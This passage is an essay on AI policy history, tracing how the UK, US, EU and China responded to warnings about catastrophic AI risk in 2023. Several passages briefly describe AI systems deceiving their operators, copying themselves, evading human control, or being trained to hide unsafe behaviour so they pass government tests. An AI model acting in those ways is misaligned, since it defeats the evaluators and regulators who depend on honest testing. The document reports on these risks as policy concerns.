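A month after Clarke's article, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which described a similar network in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, was paying more than a dozen fellows to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal and had come straight from OpenAI.

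The dates again make it hard to credit the fellows with the turn. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, quotes Horizon's notice that its 2023 fellows were starting work "this summer". Bordelon mentions former fellows, so some must have started earlier, but in the spring the programme was too small and too new to account for what the White House did.

Older connections had more time to influence policy. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND who had worked with Matheny in the White House, wrote a proposal for licensing advanced AI. In an email of 19 April, four weeks before Sam Altman asked the Senate for licences, he said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Matheny was running RAND by then, and Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million that April and May for research on AI and biosecurity. RAND replied that the money did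 not influence its recommendations. In Kingdon's terms, Alstott was a policy entrepreneur with a proposal ready when the policy window opened. He had no power to open it, and Congress did not create a licensing system.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Bordelon that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had mentioned candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. Levine said the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and for Martin Heinrich, one of Schumer's three leads, said the senators made their own decisions. The office of Todd Young, another of the three, said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little involvement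 in AI policy.

The journalist Ezra Klein made almost the opposite complaint that summer. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, that friends who feared for humanity's survival had not read Schumer's speech on AI and could not identify the officials working on AI. Policymakers therefore relied on the people building the systems, such as Altman and Demis Hassabis. In Britain, Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to New Statesman (2026).

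Klein and Bordelon could both be right, because a few well-funded professionals can work in Washington while most people who share their fears talk mainly to one another. Klein also thought policymaking depends on a very small number of trusted people. If so, a dozen fellows could considerably influence the details of a bill. But when Klein spoke, members of Congress still seemed to him more afraid of slowing innovation than of letting it go too fast.

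### Whether AI ethics had filled the agenda

Critics of the Washington network also had influence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022. It focuses on discrimination, privacy and people's right to an explanation. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study published in August 2022, some experts in this field had already suggested that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues.

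AI safety and AI ethics researchers also mostly worked separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations were within one field or the other. An official who asked only ethics researchers for advice would probably have heard little about loss of control.

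But the Blueprint came out in the same month as the chip controls, so attention to civil rights did not stop another part of the same administration from acting on expectations of very powerful AI. Ethics campaigners also don't seem to have been responsible for removing human survival from the European Parliament's robotics resolution, since Kaja Kallas, who proposed the deletion, was not a spokesperson for them.

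In 2023 the complaint was mostly that talk of distant AI dangers crowded out present ones. A *Nature* editorial that June urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and the essay *Big bang, low bar* criticises it for this. Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would give AI "one shot" and then move on, so that a law about distant dangers would use up the only chance to deal with present ones. If official attention is that scarce, ethics campaigners could equally have used it up before 2023.

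### Testing the distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of this argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how serious they would be.

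The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Ratings of immediate harms also rose in February, by 0.18 points, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Their June rise of 0.12 was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In June, every group rated AI as more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

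One result points the other way. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same allowance, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The June experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which is within its margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way. A true fall as large as May's is therefore unlikely among Americans, but the June experiment did not retest Britons.

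These experiments are weak evidence about how officials set priorities. Participants could rate every danger as serious, whereas a minister who assigns ten civil servants to one problem cannot assign them to another. Participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, while an agenda forms over months of meetings. And Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms, but the explanation of the earlier neglect requires the opposite effect, that concern about present harms kept extinction off the agenda.

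The measures governments adopted are better evidence of how officials spent their time. Biden's order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and required reports on dangerous models. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts harmful uses such as social scoring and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Ten American foundations also announced more than $200 million on 1 November 2023 for work on issues such as AI's present harms. Support for policy staff was less balanced, and a critic quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money for AI fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided".

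At Bletchley, catastrophic risks did displace other harms to some extent. Three of the four roundtables on risk covered misuse, sudden advances or loss of control, and only one covered harms to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes were the best place to address those harms. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, objected that this choice decided "who gets attention, and consequently who gets power". Attention was scarce because a two-day meeting has a fixed number of sessions, but a government with several ministries and years to work is much less constrained.

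Some official bodies still leave out loss of control. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by AI committees in US states with research papers from human-computer interaction and related fields. Misinformation appears in 44% of the committee reports and 46% of the papers. AI systems that pursue their own goals, or conflict with human ones, appear in 48% of the papers and in none of the committee reports. The committees also gave little attention to concerns typical of these papers, such as AI devaluing human creative effort. They evidently did not adopt the researchers' agenda, so ethics researchers can hardly have crowded out loss of control. State politicians may regard runaway AI as a federal matter.

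## Whether governments had lacked tools or a responsible ministry

Some officials may have set catastrophic AI risk aside because they saw nothing useful they could do about it. A civil servant who raises a problem without a remedy only worries the minister, and a minister can leave a problem outside their department to someone else. If this explains the neglect, new tools should have appeared shortly before the 2023 turn. If governments instead used laws and institutions that had existed for years, or committed to act before looking for tools, a lack of tools can hardly have been what held them back.

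Officials who wrote about catastrophic AI risk before 2023 seldom attributed inaction to a lack of tools or a responsible ministry. In 2016 the White House argued almost the reverse, that ordinary policies on security and research would be adequate whether or not the fears were justified. The explanation fits some advocates better. One had expected little from policy because he knew of none that seemed likely to help.

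Most of the 2023 measures had an older law, institution or practice behind them. The table includes the compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the amount of computation used to train a model.

| Measure of 2023 | What officials drew on | Reused, adapted or new |
|---|---|---|
| American reports on large training runs | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Reused |
| British AI taskforce | COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce | Adapted |
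| Government tests for dangerous abilities | Tests that a non-profit ran for OpenAI and Anthropic | Adapted |
| Compute threshold | Research on scaling from 2020 | New |
| Early access to unreleased models | Talks with three companies | New |
| AI safety institutes | The British taskforce | New |
| International scientific report | The United Nations climate panel | New, with a precedent in another field |

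### A vaccine taskforce for AI

Rishi Sunak's government modelled its AI taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which had delegated authority to make decisions quickly. According to the UK government's press release of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go to infrastructure for foundation models and to buying AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months. Ministers also promised work on safety and reliability, largely so that businesses and the public would trust AI enough to use it.

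When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce in June, ministers kept its £100 million and its reporting line to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary but changed its work. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research ahead of the autumn summit as a key focus for the coming months. The government therefore had the money and the organisation before it made safety a focus. It could have set up the same unit in 2021 if it had wanted one, because it already had the Vaccine Taskforce, created in 2020, as a template. The lack of that template before the pandemic slightly supports the view that governments lacked the tools in the 2010s, but ministers founded a centre for data ethics in 2018 without it.

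The government did lack expertise. In his first progress report for the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, the technology department's roughly 1,500 civil servants included only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. By late October, his *Second progress report* (2023) put his team's combined experience at 150 years. That is a crude measure of ability, but the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) also counts over 30 technical researchers by the following spring. The government largely repaired the shortage within a year of deciding to. It might have found hiring harder in 2019, when it could not offer researchers access to unreleased models.

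In November the government split the taskforce. The new AI Safety Institute took over safety research and testing, while the department kept the original jobs of finding public uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for early tests: misuse by criminals and weapon makers, harms to society such as bias, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. The loss-of-control tests would check whether a model could deceive its human operators, replicate without help, or adapt when people tried to intervene.

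Officials warned that these tests might not reveal everything a model could do, and they said the institute would not declare any system safe, decide on releases or act as a regulator. They also promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–2025 level each year until the end of the decade, provided the need persisted. A government that had been waiting for reliable tests would hardly have committed long-term to a testing body before it had them.

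### Access without the weights

The institute could test a model before release only if the company gave it access. TIME reports that Britain was the first country to get the leading laboratories to promise such access. Sunak's officials had good reasons for asking for the model weights as well. With the weights, they could have examined a model more deeply than by typing questions into it, and run it on secure government computers to check whether it contained classified information about nuclear or biological weapons.

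The companies saw the weights as their most valuable property. They had spent heavily to protect them from thieves and expected other governments, some undemocratic, to demand the same access. After officials dropped their request for access, they still had to prevent the companies from watching the tests, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. Under the compromise, the laboratories agreed not to log the institute's tests on their servers or ask individual testers to identify themselves.

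Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in the summit talks, described the resulting principle to MPs a week after Bletchley. Governments, he said, should test a model at least in the form the public would get (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Officials can test a model through a chatbot if that is how people will use it. If users will be able to fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data, officials need to test it that way too. They need the whole model if the company plans to publish it.

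By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch, according to TIME. This arrangement is the best example of a tool that governments did not have before 2023. It required only a request that three companies were willing to grant, without a new law or invention. It is hard to know whether they would have granted it in 2020, when no prime minister had asked and OpenAI was much smaller and had no popular product.

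### A law from 1950

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 imposed its reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to give presidents power over industry for national defence. The Act's best-known part, Title I, lets the government move its own orders to the front of a company's queue. Biden used the much milder Title VII, under which the government gathers information (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). According to a post by the Institute for Law & AI, the Commerce Department relied on section 705 of that title when it later proposed a lasting rule. Officials normally use that section to send companies questionnaires on subjects such as research, suppliers and finances, and they can subpoena records.

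*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. It gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically; and evading human control through deception. Biden had been vaguer in public, but his lawyers included loss of control in a definition that carried legal duties.

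A developer cannot apply this definition before training a model because, as Clifford told MPs, nobody can say in advance what a model will be able to do. But the developer knows how much computation it plans to use, so until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

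Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power. The order set that threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly this size, running at full speed, would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

to reach the threshold for a model. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so it would take longer. Officials could thus learn about the machines before anyone had built a model with them.

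The companies also had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until the government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote guidance on testing, companies had to include any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events and self-replication. The reporting section did not require companies to run such tests, and it did not let officials stop a release. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) summarises remarks by Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, who was preparing to collect the information through a survey in January 2024.

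The government could have sent such a survey years earlier. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, argued two and a half years before the order that officials could use section 705 to collect information about AI research and forecast milestones. The Commerce Department had published only one assessment of American AI by then, in 1994. In 2016 the White House wanted companies to report approaching milestones voluntarily, although section 705 was already in force. Baker wrote for CSET, whose first director joined the Biden White House, so the idea could easily have reached officials, though this does not prove they took it from him.

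The Defense Production Act was available but contested. When President George H. W. Bush signed an extension of the Act in 1992, he warned that using section 705 in peacetime would intrude on business owners and workers. At a U.S. House hearing after Biden's order, a member of Congress from South Carolina asked what AI reports had to do with defence production and called the use of the Act illegal. She cited the attorneys general of 20 states. The Mercatus Center, a free-market American research group, also objected. But the Institute for Law & AI judged from the public comments on the proposed rule that a court challenge was unlikely. An official who tried to use the Act in 2019 might have met the same resistance, but that would not have meant that no tool existed.

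Other laws might also have served. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) names five powers as particularly promising, including export controls and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers. It came out nine months after the order, when lawyers had a new reason to look for such powers, so it is better evidence that the powers existed than that officials had known how to apply them. Baker's paper is stronger on this point because he wrote it before the turn.

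### A target, a trigger and a test

An official with a legal power still needs to know which companies to question, when to question them, and what to look for. Before 2023, governments more plausibly lacked this knowledge than the legal power.

Governments lacked a target because of how they had defined the problem. In 2016 the White House worried about "General AI", a future system that no company had. Officials could instead have asked about the largest models of the day, which the term "frontier AI" later gave them a way to name. But the British think tanks' paper on regulating "frontier" models and the taskforce's new name both came after Sunak had announced his summit, too late to have caused the turn. Even in November, British officials called the term "contested" and said the institute would also study narrow systems with high potential for harm.

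The idea of a computation threshold predated Biden's order. The scaling research of 2020 had given governments a reason to watch computation, and both the pause letter and the British white paper had raised the idea by the end of March 2023. A government that took the research seriously could have set a threshold in 2020, but it would have been hard to know where to set it until companies were spending enough to approach dangerous abilities. The passage of Biden's order that sets the threshold at 10^26 operations does not explain the figure.

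Computation is also a rough guide to danger, as the separate figure for biological models implies. A small model trained on hazardous data may be more dangerous than a large one built for harmless tasks. Governments have since chosen different triggers. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold for general-purpose models, and China requires companies to register services offered to the public. In June 2026 President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, asked agencies to identify the models of concern through classified tests of their cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That method depends on tests that hardly existed in 2023.

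Those tests, known as dangerous-capability evaluations, give the strongest support to the explanation that governments lacked tools. The Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4, whose results OpenAI published in March 2023, were an early example. The center's testing team, ARC Evals, had done similar work for Anthropic, and Hogarth's taskforce made it a partner. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and spent six months testing it, mostly with its own staff. So the practice was less than a year old when Sunak met the chief executives, and companies and their contractors did almost all of the testing.

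Clifford gave two reasons why this was not enough. Companies lack the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that they would need to test for the worst dangers. And OpenAI could spend six months testing because it then had no serious competitor in chatbots, whereas it would be under pressure to release its next model. The second reason could not have applied before ChatGPT, but the first applied as much in 2016 as in 2023.

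The lack of tests was partly due to the lack of capable models. A tester who asked GPT-2, released in 2019, for help with a biological attack would have learned little from its garbled answers. To that extent, the tools explanation overlaps with the claim that governments were waiting for evidence. But governments did not wait for the tests before acting. The taskforce was only beginning to plan its evaluations in the summer of 2023, after the Prime Minister had committed Britain to leading on AI safety.

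### A scientific report with a climate precedent

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned an international report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on the scientific evidence about advanced AI. Clifford told the committee that the idea came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Each participating country would nominate experts, mostly academics, and the British institute would provide the secretariat. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes the interim version as the first joint international effort to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI.

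The climate panel dates from 1988, so governments could have copied it at any point in the years they neglected AI risk. A report of this kind costs little, is not binding, and would have suited a government that wanted to defer the question without ignoring it. The European Parliament's 2017 call for research into long-term risks could have led to one. It is less clear what such a report would have contained in 2018, when there were few studies of dangerous AI abilities to summarise and most AI researchers thought human-level AI was decades away.

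### Who owned the problem

Until February 2023, no single British ministry was responsible for AI. Two departments, one for business and one for digital matters and culture, published the 2021 AI strategy jointly with the Office for AI, according to the references in Ritchie and colleagues. Ministers admitted in that strategy that relying on existing regulators could produce overlaps and contradictions. Four regulators had set up a forum in 2020 to coordinate their work. Data protection, competition and online content each had a regulator, but none of these regulators was responsible for the risk of losing control over AI.

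Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in February 2023, three months before he took up extreme risks. The timing fits the explanation that governments had lacked a responsible ministry, and the new department was a natural place to put the taskforce. But the same department published the white paper in March and declined to act on foundation models, so having a responsible ministry was not enough.

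The push came from Downing Street. Sunak raised the risks with the chief executives himself, and Hogarth reported to him as well as to the technology secretary. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. But the technology department employed the staff, and its most senior civil servant answered for the spending. Without it, the business department could presumably have housed the taskforce.

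The United States acted without a new ministry. Biden divided the work among existing departments and gave them deadlines of 90 to 270 days. The Commerce Department was to collect the reports, NIST to write testing guidance, the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and the Department of Homeland Security to set up an advisory board. Congress never created the agency that Sam Altman and several senators had wanted. The White House had assigned the subject once before, to the 2016 subcommittee. Responsibility was spread across about as many agencies in 2023 as it had been then, but this time a president had ordered each of them to produce something by a set date.

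In July 2026 the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced that responsibility for the institute would pass to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. It also created a new AI taskforce and again cited the vaccine unit as a model. The new taskforce is meant to raise growth and improve public services, much as the original was in April 2023.

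## How the UK, the US, the EU and China responded to the same shock

By the summer of 2023, officials in London, Washington, Brussels and Beijing all knew about ChatGPT and GPT-4 and had heard the researchers' warnings. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but China's leaders were discussing general AI by April. Since all four governments faced much the same shock, the differences in their responses must come from local factors, such as a law already under negotiation, a company the government wanted to protect, or a prime minister looking for an international role.

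| | Position before 2023 | Champion | Framing in 2023 | Main instrument | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Light rules through existing regulators | Rishi Sunak | Extreme risks from frontier AI | Summit and safety institute, no new law | November 2023 |
| US | Voluntary principles at home, chip controls abroad | Joe Biden | Present harms and national security together | Voluntary commitments, then reporting duties | July and October 2023 |
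| EU | Draft law on uses of AI | The European Parliament's negotiators | "Systemic risk" from the most capable models | Binding law with a compute threshold | Agreed December 2023, in force August 2024 |
| China | Support for applied AI, rules on algorithms | Xi Jinping and the Politburo | Growth, with social and political control | Interim measures on generative AI | July 2023 |

Scholars often attribute such differences to national traditions of regulation. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) contrasts Britain's flexible, sector-by-sector rules and America's decentralised system with China's centralised control. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls the Chinese approach a hybrid, because provinces and companies compete hard under central direction. Traditions can explain which instrument a government chose, but they are a poor explanation of when it acted. British ministers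 changed course between March and June 2023, although the country's regulatory tradition had not changed.

### A European law already in progress

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would regulate AI according to its use. It would ban a few uses, place strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that filters job applications, and leave most alone. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the eventual deal, cites the Commission's estimate that at most 5% to 15% of applications would count as high-risk. A company that supplied a pre-trained model would only have to cooperate with whoever built a product on it. The Act's purpose is to improve the functioning of the EU's internal market, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2024). A law designed this way did not obviously cover a model that might be dangerous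 before anyone had turned it into a product.

General-purpose models entered the draft in stages, beginning before ChatGPT's release. EU governments negotiate laws in the Council of the EU, whose presidency passes to another country every six months. Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France, which held it next, proposed extending some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems if customers used them for high-risk purposes. Under the Czech presidency, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The position kept the French idea but postponed the details, and developers could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms.

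The Council was therefore dealing with general-purpose AI before the shock, but only as a component of products that the law already covered. The European Parliament worked more slowly and could take ChatGPT into account. Its June 2023 position would have required developers of foundation models to identify the harm their models might do to health, rights, the environment and democracy, and to reduce it with help from independent experts. Europe's binding rules are partly an accident of timing, because if the Parliament had finished when the Council did, the two might have settled the law before anyone proposed duties on the models themselves.

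### How the threshold came to be 10^25

That autumn, negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission discussed heavier duties for the most capable models. The structure resembles the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts basic duties on all online platforms and stricter ones on the largest. For AI models, the negotiators chose training computation as the measure of size. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the idea to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and notes that a prominent paper of July 2023 had given 10^26 operations as an example threshold. Negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 and settled on 10^25.

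That is a tenth of the figure in President Biden's order, so the smallest computing cluster covered by the order's reporting rule would reach it in about 28 hours at full speed, rather than the 11.6 days needed to reach Biden's. Biden's threshold was above every model then in existence. But by July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed the European threshold, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar who commented the day after the deal, still thought the European threshold too high because, to his knowledge, it caught only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and one or two others. The European Commission says it intended to capture the most advanced models, made by a handful of companies.

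A model that crosses the computation threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. The company can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model on other grounds, such as having 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The rule needed some flexibility because smaller models trained on more and better data can outperform larger ones, so any fixed amount of computation becomes a worse guide over time.

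The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" broadly. Recital 110, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, including help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

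The last phrase appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, signed five weeks before the deal, so European legislators probably took it from there. Britain had negotiated the phrase but would not legislate, and the phrase ended up in the explanation of a binding European law. The legislators also attributed warnings of the gravest dangers to other people, much as Sunak and von der Leyen did in their speeches. The largest event the recital describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city" or community, far short of extinction.

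### The November objections

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), France, Germany and Italy asked their partners to drop the two-tier plan. They wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI and leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards describing what each model can do, its limits and the results of studies on bias and security. There would be no penalties at first. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), carrying a Reuters report, described the proposed commitments as voluntary but binding, which shows how hard the idea was to define.

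The three governments said openly that they took this position because they wanted rules under which "European players can emerge and carry our voice and values" in a global race. They wrote about protecting models against abuse but never mentioned a loss of control or mass death, although all three had signed the Bletchley Declaration 17 days earlier. Signing it evidently did not stop them from opposing binding rules on the models it described.

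France had reversed its position. Eighteen months earlier, it had been the country proposing to bring general-purpose AI into the Act, according to Kraus (2025) in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. Since then, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an early member of President Macron's party, had warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, also attributes the joint paper to pressure from Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha. This is among the clearest cases of company influence in 2023, because the French government supported duties on general-purpose AI until it had a national champion to protect, although ministers who wanted a European competitor to OpenAI may have needed little persuading.

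For several weeks the whole law was in doubt. The three governments had distanced themselves from the plan before they circulated their paper on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation* describes members of the Parliament walking out of a meeting over the request to exempt foundation models. A Parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that the joint paper was "a declaration of war". The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

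Negotiators settled the question in the first 22 hours of talks that began on 6 December, and they announced a deal on the whole Act on 8 December. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The three governments got part of what they wanted, because developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, though the code is backed by law.

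These duties later gave officials a reason to hire specialists in loss of control, which most of those who drafted the product-safety law in 2021 probably did not expect. In late 2025 the Commission awarded contracts to outside experts, including METR, the successor to the team that had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, to help its regulators spot models evading human oversight (The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*).

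### What China's leaders meant by risk

Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in 2017 that rarely mentioned general systems. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence", to innovation and to preventing risks. Jiang and Feng, reporting for the South China Morning Post, described this as the first Politburo statement to mention AGI. The statement came three days before the news that Hinton had left Google and almost four weeks before the Downing Street meeting, so China's leaders cannot have been responding to his resignation or to the later extinction statement.

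The statement is less striking in context. The Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so the leaders may have been thinking of chatbots. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* translates the passage, which is about new sources of economic growth. The sentence comes after plans for electric-car charging stations. A week later, according to Pan's *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*, Xi urged the country to use AI to modernise its industry.

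Xi returned to the risks at a Party meeting on 30 May, by coincidence the day the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* reports that participants called for better security governance of internet data and AI and for protecting "political security", which in Party usage means above all the safety of the Party's own rule. Chinese and Western leaders were both warning about AI that week, but a chatbot that criticised the Party would have been a serious danger only to the Chinese leaders.

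In July Chinese regulators issued interim measures on generative AI, building on their existing rules for recommendation algorithms. Companies had to keep model output in line with "core socialist values". Providers of services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people also had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures applied only to services offered to the public, so a laboratory that trained a very powerful model and kept it to itself had no duties under them. That limit makes sense if the main worry is what citizens will read, but a regulator afraid of losing control of a model would want to know about it much earlier, as Biden's officials did when they required reports on training.

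Some Chinese officials and scientists did share the Western worry. In the weeks after the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government announced measures that mostly concerned shortages of computing power and data, which American export controls had probably made worse. But Heide found that the city also wanted independent bodies to develop tests for models, and wanted more research on making AI follow human intentions. Western safety researchers would recognise both aims. The ideas of the Beijing Academy of AI, whose staff discussed self-copying models with Matt Clifford's team that autumn, were therefore close to local policy.

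Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He called for AI to remain under human control and objected to countries forming exclusive groups to hold back others' AI development. The objection seems to be a complaint about the US chip controls. China could thus support international safety rules and attack American policy in the same document. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, but not the declaration of the next summit, in Seoul, six months later.

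Economic growth seems to have remained China's main priority. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* cites Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who represented China at Bletchley, as evidence that the government regards AI chiefly as a way to transform the economy, especially manufacturing. The Politburo held no study session on AI in 2023. It had held one in 2018 and held the next in April 2025, when Xi called for new AI laws and risk monitoring, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

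### London's search for a role

Britain had reason to want a distinctive position. In the foreword to the March 2023 white paper, Michelle Donelan wrote that leaving the EU had freed the country to choose rules that would make it "an AI superpower". Economic growth was weak. Ritchie and colleagues write that Britain lacked America's direct influence over AI companies, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. It did have DeepMind, good universities and a reputation for hosting. In June Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

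This ambition helps explain why Sunak chose the most extreme risks. The G7 was already working on a general code of conduct for AI developers, and the EU had its law. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums (ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023)). This is unusually direct evidence, since an official might have been expected to say only that the danger was grave. White also called it a new kind of challenge for the whole world, so Sunak could have had both motives. A country trying to avoid duplication could have chosen another subject, such as AI in medicine, and Sunak is unlikely to have thought of extinction without that spring's warnings.

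Critics also saw a commercial motive. OpenAI and Anthropic had opened offices in London, and a summit on distant dangers was less likely to drive them away than a law on present ones. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the AI Act through the European Parliament, told the same reporters that it made no sense to acknowledge a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it". He also said that everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" until the pause letter. He was defending his own law, and Britain had at least created the institute, but he was right that Sunak's strong language did not lead to binding rules.

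### Washington's companies

The American government had little need to attract AI companies or hold an international gathering to talk to them, because most of the leading developers were American and their chief executives could be at the White House within days. It could get promises from them directly, and Biden could impose duties on them by executive order. Ben Buchanan, by then a White House adviser on AI, said the G7's code of conduct for developers was "built heavily upon" the companies' promises, according to Kraus.

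Having the companies at home also brought more people into the debate. Civil rights advocates already had influence in the White House, and Vice President Harris's office helped to get civil society leaders invited to Bletchley. As reporters noted at the time, Sunak's speeches stressed "doomsday scenarios" while Washington's stressed tangible problems such as bias and lost jobs. Biden's order, however, also covered biological weapons and models that evade human control. Only the American government imposed a duty in 2023 aimed directly at such models.

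### Different responses and a shared silence

The comparison is good evidence that local institutions and interests shaped what governments did. The EU already had a draft law, so its legislators amended it. China's regulators had rules for algorithms and a long practice of controlling speech, and they extended both to chatbots. Britain used its ability to bring parties together, and the US used its influence over the companies. Some of the institutions involved have lasted. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a British institute that has evaluated more than 30 frontier systems and a US centre, formerly the safety institute, that is working on standards for AI agents.

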